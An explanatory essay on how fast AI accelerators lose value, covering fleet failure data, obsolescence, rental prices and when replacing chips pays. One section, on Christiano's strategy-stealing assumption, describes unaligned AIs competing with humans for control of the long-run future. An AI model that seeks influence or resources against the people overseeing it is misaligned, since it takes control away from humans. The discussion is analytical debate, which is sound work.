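# How Fast AI Chips Lose Value, and Whether Compute Can Be Saved for Later Use

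## What it would mean to store value in compute

Compute is the capacity to carry out calculations. Most of the compute behind modern AI comes from AI chips, or accelerators, which are processors specialised for AI work, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units. Companies buy these chips expecting them to last several years, then run their own AI systems on them or rent them out by the hour. Investors, lenders and some people interested in the long-term future want to know how long the chips keep their value, because they are expensive and AI depends on them.

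Suppose a group owns 10,000 AI chips today. Its members expect AI to shape the coming decades and want a say in how, but they don't yet agree on what to ask for and give themselves five years to decide. Can they keep the chips until then and still have roughly as much power as they have now? They could store the chips in a warehouse, run them, rent them out, or sell them and buy newer ones in year five. The result of each choice depends on how chips lose value, and on what "value" means to a group that wants this kind of influence.

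### The chip and its hours

The group owns a stock of chips, which yields a flow of running hours. Cloud companies rent out this flow in GPU-hours, each of which is one GPU running for one hour. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026), a paper on metering compute, puts a month of one GPU at full load at about 730 GPU-hours, the same quantity the exchange operator CME Group chose for each contract in its planned compute futures. At that rate, the group's chips yield about 7.3 million GPU-hours a month, or 438 million over the five years of deliberation.

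None of those hours can be stored. *Two-Sided Market Design for Goods with Perishable Utility* (2025), which deals with markets for the spare time of idle computers, notes that unused compute capacity, unlike physical perishables, vanishes the moment its time slot ends. A group that leaves its 10,000 chips in a warehouse for five years loses 438 million GPU-hours and ends up with old chips. Wear is a partial exception. If running a chip brings its failure closer, idling it saves some hours for later, but that helps only if those hours are still worth having.

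Economists have long kept these two sides of capital apart. The OECD's *Measuring Capital* (2009), a manual for national statisticians, treats a machine both as a source of services to production and as a store of value, and connects the two with one equation. In a working market, the price P of an asset equals all the income it will bring in, discounted to the present:

P = c₁/(1 + r) + c₂/(1 + r)² + … + cₙ/(1 + r)ⁿ

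Here c₁ is the income in the first year, c₂ the income in the second, and so on until the asset stops working after n years. The rate r is the yearly return the owner could earn elsewhere. A chip's income is its net rent, which is its rental income minus the cash cost of running it, mainly power and space.

The manual gives the example of a machine that lasts eight years and brings in $10 in its first. Its efficiency falls by an eighth of the original level each year, r is 5%, and the price of new machines rises by 2% a year. The machine is worth $40.12 new, $32.12 after one year and $24.81 after two. Income drops by only 11% in the second year, to $8.93, but by the start of that year the machine's price has dropped by 20%, because the owner has one fewer year of service to sell. Similarly, a six-month-old car may run as well as it did when new and still sell for a fifth less.

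A chip's price today reflects the net rents buyers expect it to earn over the years ahead. If they come to expect higher rents, an ageing chip can rise in price even though it has fewer hours of use left.

### Three ways a chip loses worth

If a chip breaks, its owner loses the chip's remaining computing time and the price it could have been resold for. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) names extreme thermal stress as a possible cause of higher failure rates in GPUs.

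A chip can also become obsolete while it still works perfectly. The OECD manual takes its definition of obsolescence from the economists Hulten and Wykoff, who in 1981 described it as the value that existing capital loses because it no longer suits economic conditions or because something technically better is available. Nvidia's V100, a chip from 2018, is a clear example. *DumpsterCluster* (2026), which describes an effort to run a 70-billion-parameter language model on second-hand GPUs, reports that by March 2026 used V100s were selling for $60, a loss of 99.4%, and used A100s, the next generation, for $1,900, a loss of 84.2%. The V100s could still do the calculations, but buyers had better ways to do them.

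Electricity drives much of this loss in value. A data centre has a fixed supply of power, and each new generation of chips does more work per watt. Mihir Kshirsagar (2025), in *AI Chip Lifespans*, argues that once the gap is wide enough, powering and cooling an old chip costs more than its output sells for, and its resale value approaches zero regardless of its value in the owner's accounts. According to the OECD, a rise in energy prices alone can make a power-hungry machine obsolete. However, *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* points out that owners can move older chips to less demanding tasks, where they keep earning money well after better chips become available.

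The remaining loss is dilution, which happens when everyone else's capacity grows faster than the group's. If the world's installed AI compute doubles and the group buys nothing, its share halves, even though its chips run exactly as before. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) builds a theoretical model in which AI assets depreciate mainly because the technological frontier advances and competitors innovate, with physical decay playing a minor role. That model combines obsolescence and dilution, which the group would want to separate. Chips become obsolete only when something else does the same job more cheaply, but the group's share would be diluted even if everyone else kept buying the same chip.

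### What the accounts record

Accounts track these losses only loosely. Suppose each of the 10,000 chips costs $30,000 (a round figure for illustration) and the group's accountant assigns it a useful life of six years. The accountant then records an expense of $5,000 per chip each year, called book depreciation, and values each chip at $25,000 after the first year. If a one-year-old chip sells for only $18,000, its market value has fallen by $12,000, which is its economic depreciation. The group's accounts would then list the chips at $250 million, although they would sell for $180 million.

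Economic depreciation can also be lower than accounting depreciation. In October 2026, the Hungarian site HardverFokusz, citing the data firm Silicon Data, reported in *A GPU már nem amortizálódik, hanem felértékelődik* that Nvidia's B200 chips were reselling at 158% of their original price. At that rate, a $30,000 chip would sell for $47,400. Its economic depreciation would be minus $17,400, but the accountant would still record $5,000 of depreciation for the year.

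The largest data-centre owners, such as Amazon and Microsoft, spread the cost of their chips over roughly five or six years. But an analyst named Brightman argues that the hardware loses its value in about three (Fortune, 2026).

The OECD defines "economic depreciation" more narrowly, as the difference in price between a new machine and a one-year-old machine at the same date. This leaves out any change in the price of the whole class. In the OECD manual's example, a new machine costs $40.92 after the first year and the one-year-old machine is worth $32.12, so depreciation is $8.80. The owner's wealth has fallen by only $8.00, because the price of new machines rose during the year. When prices for the whole class are falling, the owner loses more than the measure records. The manual accepts that anyone who wants to keep the purchasing power of their wealth intact should count such price changes.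 The group with 10,000 chips wants to do this, so for its purposes economic depreciation means the whole fall in market value.

### Influence that can wait

If the group cared only about wealth, it could sell the chips and buy shares. The reason to ask about compute in particular comes from a debate over who will control the future in a world with very capable AI. The worry is that "unaligned" AIs, meaning AIs whose goals differ from those of the people around them, will be better than people at gaining that control.

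In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) described the assumption that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans could use an analogous strategy to capture a similar amount of flexible influence. The name comes from game theory. In a symmetrical game where an extra move never hurts, the second player cannot have a guaranteed winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy. Suppose humans control 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls 1%. The humans could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI, and each group could copy the AI's strategy for gaining influence. If the copying works, humanity should expect to end up with about 99% of the influence.

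The word "flexible" is important here because people mostly have not settled what they want from the long-run future. An unaligned AI in this picture has a definite goal, and everything it acquires can serve that goal from the start. People can copy the AI's way of gathering resources, but whatever they gather has to remain usable for purposes they have yet to choose. In the discussion under the post, Christiano described the instruction a person might give to an AI assistant: "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want."

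Working out what one wants takes time, perhaps five years for the group with the chips and perhaps far longer for humanity. Influence gained now is flexible only if it lasts that long or can be exchanged for something that does. If compute does not last, an AI with a fixed goal can still use each GPU-hour for that goal as it becomes available. The undecided group has to use its hours on something it may later regret, trade them for a longer-lasting asset, or leave them unused. The AI's chips age just as fast, so it suffers the same loss if it also has to wait before acting. But the group probably loses more to decay, because it is still deciding what it wants and so has longer to wait.

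On a podcast in 2024, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wondered whether a universal basic income might give way to "universal basic compute". Under this idea, as TechSpot reported, everyone would get a share of the compute behind a future model, which they could use, resell or donate. That would put many more people in the group's position. If the share comes as running time, a recipient who cannot decide how to use it will have to resell it or lose it.

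Wei Dai raised several objections to Christiano's premise in the same discussion. One was that if some of what people want depends on acting early, influence they preserve perfectly may still come too late to get it. Dai also doubted that the copying would work, since people make mistakes that an ideal strategist would not and may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to imitate it. Christiano shared some of the worry, and feared that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed a good idea at the time. These are reasons to doubt that holding resources is enough, but they do not make it less useful to know whether a given resource can be held at all.

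### A durable asset or a perishable good

One of two positions on that question is that compute is perishable. The economist David McWilliams, in an interview with Fortune (2025), called GPUs "digital lettuce". *AllBirds (the one that sells shoes) Goes All In on AI* (2026), a post on the blog 12 Grams of Carbon, argues the point with Intel's Pentium Pro, a top processor of the mid-1990s. The chip sold for $1,168, around $2,000 in today's money, and a used one now costs about $80. That is a loss of some 96% after inflation, even though demand for compute grew enormously. Cash would have lost about half its value over the same period. The example shows where a processor's price ends up after thirty years, but it is less informative about the first five, the years that matter to the group with 10,000 chips.

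The opposing view is that compute is a durable asset. In an October 2026 interview, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company's GPUs last seven or eight years, where the market had assumed four, and that lenders can accept them as collateral (赵, *黄仁勋回应焦点*, in Chinese). Huang sells the chips, so he has a strong incentive to exaggerate their lifespan. But he also said that Nvidia had guaranteed the resale value of chips in some financing deals, so the company could lose money if he is wrong.

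In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 interview, Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, described two ways to price Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. If buyers can get as many new chips as they like, the H100 has to compete with them, and each generation does far more work for its price. An H100 that rented for $2 an hour in 2024 should then rent for about $1 in 2026 and $0.70 in 2027. But if new chips are scarce, the rent depends on what the H100 can earn, which has risen because better AI models produce more and better output on the same hardware. Patel had seen AI labs sign for H100s at up to $2.40 an hour for two to three years. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports that the hourly rate on the trading platform Ornn was $3.28 by September 2026, up from $2.69 a month earlier. The scarcity account fits the 2026 market much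 better. Patel grants that unlimited new supply would lower rents, so much of the disagreement is about how long the shortage will last.

The two camps also sometimes measure different things. The worth of the group's chips in year five could mean the money they would fetch, the useful work they could do, or their share of the world's compute. A broken chip is worth nothing by any of these measures. A working H100 in 2026 earns more than forecasters of rapid decline expected and does more useful work per hour than it did when new, but it makes up a smaller share of the world's compute. If the group wants to pay for medical research, money or useful work is the right measure. If it wants influence in a contest with other holders of compute, share matters more, and Christiano's premise is about "similarly sized" groups. If the group's chips did twice as much work in five years' time but everyone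 else's capacity had grown tenfold, the group would have much less influence despite the extra work.

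## Finding out how long the hardware keeps working

The group with 10,000 chips needs to know how many of them will still run in year five. It can estimate this from the records of other large fleets. The basic calculation divides the number of failures by the total time the chips spent under observation:

q = failures ÷ GPU-years

If 1,000 GPUs run for two years and ten of them die, the annual failure rate q is ten failures divided by 2,000 GPU-years, or 0.5%. If q stays the same as the chips age, the share still working after t years is (1 − q)ᵗ, which here is 97.5% after five years.

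This calculation can be wrong because operators record many kinds of failure, most of which don't permanently disable a chip. The failure rate may also rise as chips age. If so, the rate measured in a young fleet would be too low for an old one.

### From stopped jobs to dead chips

The best-known failure figures for AI chips come from Meta's training of Llama 3 405B, a large language model. Shilov reports in *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* that the run used 16,384 H100s and stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Faults in the GPUs or the links between them caused 148 of the stoppages, and faults in the GPUs' memory caused another 72.

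The total is 220 stoppages. At the same pace, there would be about 1,490 in a year, and dividing that by 16,384 chips gives 9%. Shilov calls this an annualised failure rate and multiplies it by three to get 27% over three years.

But these events are interruptions to a job. Training on this scale splits one calculation across all the chips, so a fault in any of them can halt the whole run. A stoppage counts the same whether engineers restart the chip in minutes or throw it away, and one faulty chip can cause several. The 9% measures how often a chip interrupts the work, which for a single H100 would be about once every eleven years on average. We can't tell from it how many of the chips behind the 220 stoppages were beyond repair.

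To find out how long hardware keeps working, an analyst needs records of errors, repairs and replacements for the same machines. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues compiled these records for Delta, a supercomputer at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois, in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025). They searched Delta's logs for Nvidia's error codes, merged identical messages that came within seconds of each other, and matched the errors to the jobs running at the time. They followed 448 A100s for 895 days and 608 H100s for 146 days.

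Some errors did little harm. When a link between A100s failed, the job survived almost half the time. Other errors took a machine out of use temporarily but left no lasting damage. In one incident, a small control processor on an A100 stopped responding, the user's job failed, and the node (the server that houses the GPU) was unavailable for 23 hours, until staff cleared and rebooted it. In another, an H100 had a memory error it could not correct, and the job ended, but the node was back after two minutes.

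Replacements were far rarer. The A100s logged 14,821 critical errors, and the operators replaced four cards because they would not start. The H100s logged 1,821, and the operators replaced two cards with memory faults. These chips can swap a faulty row of memory for a spare one, but the spares in each part of the memory eventually run out.

Four A100s replaced in about 1,100 GPU-years is a rate of 0.36% a year, and two H100s replaced in 243 GPU-years is a rate of 0.82%. The true rates are uncertain because there were so few replacements. A standard 95% interval runs from 0.1% to 0.9% for the A100s and from 0.1% to 3% for the H100s. Even the top of the H100 range is a third of the figure from the Llama 3 run.

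If the group's chips failed at Delta's central rates, it would lose between 180 and 400 of its 10,000 chips in five years. Leaving the chips unused would save those few hundred at most. The group would lose more running time to repairable faults than to dead chips, at least at first. Cui and colleagues found that Delta's GPU nodes were available about 99.4% of the time. At that rate, the group would have the equivalent of about 60 chips out of action at any moment.

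Delta may have used its GPUs lightly, though. An earlier version of the study put average utilisation at about 51% for the A100s and, in their first months, 20% for the H100s. An AI company would use them more heavily. Operators also choose when to replace a card, and one who ran month-long training jobs might discard a card that Delta's staff would reset and keep.

Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, ran a much larger fleet of 27,648 V100s from 2018 to 2024. *Understanding GPU Memory Corruption at Extreme Scale* (Oles, Schmedding and colleagues, 2024) combined Summit's logs with sensor readings to study double-bit errors, in which two bits of memory flip at once and the chip can detect the error but not correct it. These errors were rare, but they always ended the job. The researchers found an association with high power draw but no significant link with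 higher temperatures.

Like much of the published research, *Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors* (2025) studies errors and doesn't count discarded cards. It compares memory errors on three supercomputers with chips of the A100's generation. The evidence on replacements at Summit is weaker. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke looked for signs that Oak Ridge had bought a second set of 27,000 GPUs and found none. That makes wholesale replacement unlikely, but the laboratory could have lost a few percent a year without buying on that scale.

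### What went wrong on Titan

Titan, Summit's predecessor at Oak Ridge, had a much worse record. It began operating in 2013 with 18,688 Nvidia K20X GPUs. *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan*, by Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues, reports that the machine at first had one failure a week, where its operators had projected one a day. GPU failures started rising in July 2015. Double-bit errors ended 47 jobs in the first two months of 2016, compared with 58 in all of 2015. At the peak, Titan was losing 12 nodes a day.

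By late 2016 investigators had traced the failures to a manufacturing fault in the card that carries the GPU, not in the chip itself. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) links the failures to resistors on the circuit board. Staff could not easily repair the part, so they had replaced about 9,500 whole cards by July 2017. They would have replaced more, but Nvidia no longer made that model.

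Heat made the fault worse. Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues (2020), in *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, analysed more than 100,000 GPU-years of service and found that reliability was closely related to the details of the cooling system. Cold air entered at the bottom of each cabinet, and the GPUs at the top failed sooner.

Estimating lifetimes from such a record takes some care, because most of the cards never failed. Of the 19,319 GPUs that Oak Ridge installed before 2016, 4,220 failed and 15,099 were still working when their records ended. For those 15,099, an analyst knows only that they lasted at least that long. Statisticians call such observations "censored". Leaving them out would make the cards look far too fragile, and treating them as immortal would err the other way. The usual solution is the Kaplan–Meier estimate:

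S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

Here S(t) is the share of cards that survive to age t. The formula has one term for each age, up to t, at which any card failed. In each term, n is the number of cards still under observation at that age and d is the number that failed. A card that leaves the record early counts in n only up to the age at which it left.

This works only if the cards that drop out are about as likely to fail as the ones that stay. That often wasn't true on Titan, because Oak Ridge chose which cards to pull using an Nvidia model that predicted which ones would fail. The model was over 90% accurate at the peak. Removing the weakest cards before they fail makes survival look better than it was. According to Goedecke, the 2020 analysis tries to account for this.

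Even so, Titan's GPUs lasted much better than its reputation suggests. By Goedecke's reading of the survival curves, more than 95% of GPUs in the coolest part of the cabinets survived three years. After six years, survival there ranged from over 90% in the best positions to just over 60% in the worst. The whole machine had 4,220 failures in roughly 100,000 GPU-years, a rate of about 4.2% a year.

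That average doesn't show the timing of Titan's failures, which is the most worrying thing about them. Failures began to rise when the machine was about two and a half years old, and Min and colleagues find that they clustered around an age of three and a half years. The Delta study followed its A100s for just under two and a half years, so it could have missed a similar flaw entirely. The 54 days of Llama 3 training could not have revealed one.

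Economists who model AI have to reduce all this to one number. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which simulates how investment in compute leads to automation and economic growth, reportedly writes off 30% of the compute stock each year and bases that rate on Titan. That is much too high for a rate of physical failure. Even Titan's worst period, when 12 nodes failed a day, was equivalent to 23% a year, and it did not last. Dividing one by three and a half years, the age around which failures clustered, gives a rate close to 30%, though Epoch AI may have reached its figure another way. That calculation applies the failed cards' typical age at failure to every card, when 78% had not failed at all. A 30% rate is easier to defend if it also covers obsolescence, but then Titan's survival data cannot be the evidence for it.

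The choice of rate matters a great deal over five years:

| Evidence | Event behind the rate | Rate per year | Left of 10,000 after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta A100s (Cui and colleagues) | Card replaced | 0.36% | 9,800 |
| Delta H100s (Cui and colleagues) | Card replaced | 0.82% | 9,600 |
| Titan (Min and colleagues; Ostrouchov and colleagues) | First serious failure of a card | 4.2% | 8,100 |
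| Llama 3 run (Shilov) | Job stopped by GPU or memory | 9% | 6,200 |
| GATE (Epoch AI) | Depreciation of compute | 30% | 1,700 |

The last column assumes a constant rate and no replacements. Its figure for the Llama 3 run is calculated as if every stoppage meant a chip had failed permanently. Reading the 9% as a permanent failure rate makes the same mistake. For physical survival alone, the plausible range is from the Delta figure to the Titan figure.

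### The claim that chips last one to three years

A much lower estimate, in circulation since October 2024, is that GPUs in data centres last one or two years at the usual utilisation of 60% to 70%, and three at most. If that were true, the group would have no working chips left in year five.

The claim has a single source. Shilov took it from a post by Tech Fund, a pseudonymous technology investor, who quoted someone described as a principal generative AI architect at Alphabet, Google's parent company. Shilov could not verify the architect's identity but found the claim plausible because modern AI chips dissipate 700 watts or more. Goedecke traced the post and suspects that the quote came from Tegus, a service that pays industry insiders to answer investors' questions. Paid insiders have a reason to sound certain, but the architect's wording was more tentative ("I think the lifespan will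 be three years at most"). The architect gave no failure counts.

Other publications then repeated the estimate. Kshirsagar uses it in *Lifespan of AI Chips* to question company accounts. He writes that technical analyses have converged on one to three years, but the post's only evidence for physical wear is the remark by the same unnamed architect. BGR's *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans* repeats the quote and adds that even lightly used chips last five years at most. Because these publications all rely on one anonymous remark, their agreement adds little support for the estimate.

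The fleet records contradict the claim that chips last three years at most. Delta's operators replaced fewer than 1% of their A100s in almost two and a half years. Those chips ran at only 51% utilisation, but the French supercomputer Jean Zay works its GPUs much harder. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré, 2026) reports that Jean Zay's GPUs spend five to six years in intensive computing, busy 85% to 94% of the time, and then several more years on lighter work. A GPU can be busy without running at full power, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, five to six years of intensive use is hard to reconcile with a three-year maximum.

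Companies have offered similar evidence. As Goedecke recounts, Google has said that it has eight-year-old TPUs running at full utilisation, and the chief executive of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server. Neither statement shows how long a typical chip lasts. Google's eight-year-old chips are the survivors, and nobody outside the company knows what share of the original batch they represent. Amazon could have kept its servers in service by replacing the cards inside them. The statements still refute a three-year maximum, since one eight-year-old chip in full use is enough to do that.

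Cloud companies' retirement dates also point to longer lives. *On GPU Depreciation*, a post from the compute-trading platform Ornn, reports that Microsoft's Azure cloud set August and September 2023 for retiring its machines with Nvidia's K80, P100 and P40 chips, which launched between 2014 and 2016. Azure set September 2025 for machines with the V100, about seven and a half years after that chip's launch. These dates put the service lives at seven to nine years.

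Those figures run from a chip's launch to the end of a rental service, so a card that Microsoft bought late would have worked for less time. A company may also retire chips that are obsolete but still work. The dates therefore don't show when the cards would have failed, but customers could still rent these models long after the age by which the architect expected the cards to fail.

### The newest racks

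All of this evidence comes from older hardware. *SSH-Net* (June 2026), a paper on predicting failure times with neural networks, still tested its method on data from Titan's GPUs, which Oak Ridge had switched off seven years earlier. Nvidia's current systems pack large numbers of more powerful chips into liquid-cooled racks, and the first of them have been running for only about two years, less time than Titan had run when its trouble began.

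Heat was the main cause of failures on Titan, so liquid cooling may make these racks more reliable, since it removes heat far better than air blown up through a cabinet. On Summit, however, memory errors were associated with high power draw and had no clear link to temperature. If that pattern holds, cooling will not fully protect chips that draw several times as much power as Summit's V100s.

Delta's H100s have 96 gigabytes of memory each, against 40 on its A100s, but both have the same maximum of 512 spare rows. Cui and colleagues found that uncorrectable memory errors were about three times as frequent per H100 as per A100. They also recorded eight cases in which an H100 failed to replace a faulty row with a spare, and none on the A100s, which were observed for much longer. Chips with even more memory could run out of spare rows sooner unless their designers provide more.

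Delta's H100s did better on other hardware faults, with almost none of the connection and control errors seen on the A100s. Cui and colleagues credit better driver software and tighter packaging, which puts the H100 in a single module with the main processor. Jean Zay may provide a useful test of liquid cooling, since its 1,456 liquid-cooled H100s arrived in 2024 and run at about 88% utilisation. In 2027 or 2028, they will reach the age at which Titan's failures clustered.

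An owner who has to commit before then can buy spare units while Nvidia still makes them. If the new chips failed as often as Delta's H100s, 400 spares would cover the group for five years. At Titan's average failure rate, the group would need about 2,000.

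## Deciding when a working chip is no longer worth running

If the group's chips fail as rarely as most fleet records suggest, nearly all of them will still work in year five, but they may no longer be worth the electricity and floor space. That depends on how much spare power and space the owner has. An old chip costs little to keep in a half-empty building, but in a full one it takes the place of a newer chip.

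### With power and space to spare

An owner with room to spare should run a chip as long as it rents for more than the cash cost of running it. The purchase price is irrelevant because switching the chip off won't recover it.

Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, puts the rent for Nvidia's A100, launched in 2020, at $1.02 to $1.58 an hour and its cash cost at about $0.40. Roughly $0.05 of that cost is electricity and $0.36 is colocation, the fee for space, cooling and a power connection in someone else's data centre. A six-year-old A100 therefore earns $0.62 to $1.18 more than it costs to run for every hour a customer rents it.

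The owner pays colocation fees even when no customer is renting the chip. If the owner pays the full $0.40 an hour around the clock, an A100 that rents for $1.02 an hour breaks even when customers rent it 39% of the time. At $1.58 an hour, it breaks even at 25%.

Zeoli estimates that A100 rents have fallen by about 18% a year since launch. If rents kept falling at that rate and the cash cost stayed the same, they would reach $0.40 in about five years from the bottom of today's range and seven from the top. The oldest A100s would then be 11 to 13 years old, so they could easily break down or lose software support first. Some customers have already committed to renting A100s for part of that time. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, signed an A100 contract in August 2026 that runs to 2029.

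Electricity has little effect on this result, since doubling its price would add only five cents an hour. Colocation is nearly nine-tenths of the cash cost, and its price rises as data centres fill up. An owner whose own building is full isn't billed for that increase, but keeping an old chip running still means losing what a newer one could earn in the same space.

### In a full building

Where power or space is the limit, the owner should compare what each chip earns per kilowatt. Replacement pays when

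(R_new − c_new − k_new) ÷ p_new > (R_old − c_old) ÷ p_old

Here R is the hourly rent, c is the hourly cash cost, and p is the power draw in kilowatts. The new chip's capital cost, k, is its purchase price and interest spread over the hours of its expected life. The old chip has no k because its owner has already paid for it. If the owner can sell the old chip, the proceeds go towards the new one and reduce k.

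The B200 belongs to Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H100's. Nvidia rates its eight-GPU H100 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.28 per GPU, and the B200 version at about 14.3, or 1.79 per GPU. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), the DumpsterCluster team, were quoted $600,000 for an eight-GPU B200 system, or $75,000 per GPU. At 9% interest over five years, with no resale value at the end, that comes to $2.20 an hour per GPU. Zeoli puts an H100's cash costs at $0.40 an hour, and scaling by power gives $0.56 for a B200.

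The trading platform Ornn put the H100's rental rate at $3.28 in September 2026. Its B200 rate rose from $6.38 to $8.92 over the following three months, according to CFi.CN's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026), a Chinese market report from early December.

| Dollars per hour | H100, September | B200, September | B200, December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | 3.28 | 6.38 | 8.92 |
| Cash cost | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
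| Capital cost | none | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| Left over | 2.88 | 3.62 | 6.16 |
| Left over per kilowatt | 2.26 | 2.03 | 3.45 |

On these figures, an owner with a full building should have kept its H100s in September and replaced them in December. The September decision was close. Zeoli cites a different index that had the H100 at $2.75 an hour in mid-September, and at that rent it would have earned $1.84 per kilowatt, slightly less than its replacement. December is clearer, because an H100 would have to rent for about $4.80 an hour to be worth keeping. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports mid-October rents below that, at $2.74 for actual deals and a median of $3.53 for advertised rates.

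If the group's 10,000 chips were H100s, they would need 12.8 megawatts. The same amount of power would run about 7,100 B200s, at a cost of $535 million.

With more power, the group wouldn't have to choose between keeping the H100s and replacing them. At $2.74 an hour per chip, a megawatt of H100s brings in about $16 million a year after cash costs. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that IREN, a data centre builder, spends $14 million to $16 million on each new megawatt. The H100s would pay for a second building in about a year. Removing them makes sense only if the owner can't get another building and grid connection soon.

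The answer also changes if new chips are unavailable. An empty slot earns nothing, so the owner again compares the H100's rent with its cash cost. A high enough price for new chips has the same effect. In September, replacing an H100 with a B200 was worthwhile only if the B200 cost less than about $61,000. In December, with the H100 at $2.74, the limit was about $173,000.

Forecasters disagree about whether chips or data-centre space will be scarce next. Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026), in *Datacenters 2027*, count more than 24 gigawatts of data centres in an advanced stage of construction for delivery in 2027, and suggest that the shortage could move to chips. Old chips would then stay in use, because there would not be enough new ones to fill the available space. CFi.CN warns that the supply of chips could instead grow faster than data centres can install them, which would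 push H100s out.

### How long the new rent has to last

The December rent is the price on a single date, but a replacement chip has to earn enough over years. If an H100 keeps earning $2.74, a B200 must average about $6.04 over five years to justify replacing it. CFi.CN estimates that a cloud company recovers the cost of its chips in about nine months at current rents, so the buyer's main risk is a fall in rents during the first year.

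There were already some signs that rents were falling. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a post on the chip-rental market, reports that SpaceX had cut its rent for Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11. A general fall in rents would favour the old chips, because new ones would not become cheaper to buy unless Nvidia also cut its prices. If the B200's $8.92 and the H100's $2.74 both dropped by 60%, the B200 would earn $0.45 per kilowatt after its capital cost and the H100 $0.55.

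Owners can protect themselves with long contracts, but long contracts pay much less. Cape Fear Advisors find that new capacity earns about $40 million per megawatt per year on contracts of three to six months, more than $20 million on three-year contracts and $9.7 million to $18.7 million on five-year contracts. IREN's chips for its Microsoft contract cost $29.0 million per megawatt, which comes to $7.5 million a year on the terms used above. After subtracting that and about $2.8 million in annual cash costs, a three-year contract at $20 million leaves $9.8 million a year, while the lowest-paying five-year contract, Microsoft's with IREN, leaves nothing.

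At the $2.40 an hour that Patel saw AI labs accept for two to three years, a megawatt of H100s leaves $13.7 million, more than either. The companies signed these contracts on different dates and for different chips, so the comparison is rough. It still suggests that the case for replacement in late 2026 depended on short-term rents, and that a cautious owner had reason to keep its H100s.

### What newer chips do better

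The replacement rule takes rents as given. Customers pay more for a newer chip because it does more work, and Cao and colleagues list the main differences:

| | V100 | A100 | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit calculations (trillions a second) | 125 | 312 | 989 | 2,250 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 16 | 80 | 80 | 192 |
| Memory speed (gigabytes a second) | 900 | 1,555 | 3,350 | 8,000 |
| Speed of links between chips (gigabytes a second) | 300 | 600 | 900 | 1,800 |

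An old chip's performance per dollar can improve, because its price can fall. In Cao and colleagues' tests with the language model Llama 70B, second-hand V100s produced 0.20 tokens (word fragments) per second for each dollar of GPU cost, compared with 0.06 for new B200s. Poor performance per watt is harder to offset, because a lower price doesn't reduce the chip's electricity use. Based on the team's carbon figures, A100s used nearly twice as much electricity per token as H100s, and B200s used about a quarter less than H100s.

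Memory limits what a chip can run at all. At two bytes per parameter, the 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes. It fits on one B200 or two H100s, but needs at least nine V100s, not counting the memory needed for the text it is processing. Chips that share a model must constantly exchange results, so slow links between them slow the model down.

Number formats matter for the same reason. A format with fewer bits takes less memory and lets a chip do more calculations each second. Some older chips could already calculate with 8-bit whole numbers. Nvidia's H100 generation added 8-bit floating-point numbers, which cover a much wider range of values, and Blackwell added 4-bit ones. A V100 can store a model in these floating-point formats but has to convert the numbers before calculating with them, so it gets only part of the benefit.

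Losing software support can end a chip's useful life more abruptly. Version 13.0 of CUDA, the software through which programs use Nvidia's chips, dropped support for the V100's generation in August 2025. The cards can still run on older versions, but new AI software is increasingly written for the newer ones. Google's cloud shut down its last machines with the P100, an even older chip, in September 2026. Zeoli notes that hardware failure was not the reason for either retirement.

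### Easier work for older chips

These drawbacks matter most in training, where thousands of chips work on one calculation and the developer wants it finished quickly. They matter less in inference, which is answering users' requests with a finished model, because many small groups of chips can handle requests separately. They matter least for batch work, such as processing a large archive overnight, because nobody is waiting for the results.

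A large owner can therefore pass its chips down from one job to the next. MBI Deep Dives' *Why I don't worry (as much) about big tech's depreciation schedule* (2025) describes an A100 that trains models from 2021, answers requests at high speed from 2024 and moves to cheap bulk inference in 2026. The author had earlier criticised technology companies for assuming long chip lives, and changed position partly because of this argument. The argument is weaker for a company with a narrow line of business. Jonathan Ross, the founder of the chip company Groq, favours writing chips off over a single year. The group with 10,000 chips has no databases or video services of its own to run on ageing hardware, so it would have to find customers who do.

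Kshirsagar doubted in December 2025 that there were enough such customers. H100s then rented for about $2.10 an hour and A100s for $1.35, and Kshirsagar expected a much larger gap if the cascade was working. But in Cao and colleagues' tests with Llama 70B, H100s mostly did about twice the work of A100s, for 1.6 times the rent. Customers were therefore paying more per unit of work on the older chip, which looks like healthy demand. Kshirsagar also argued that rents were too low to justify what the chips had cost. That may well have been true in 2025, but it is a reason not to buy more chips, not a reason to shut down existing ones. Renting out an A100 at $1.35 an hour still brought in over three times its cash cost.

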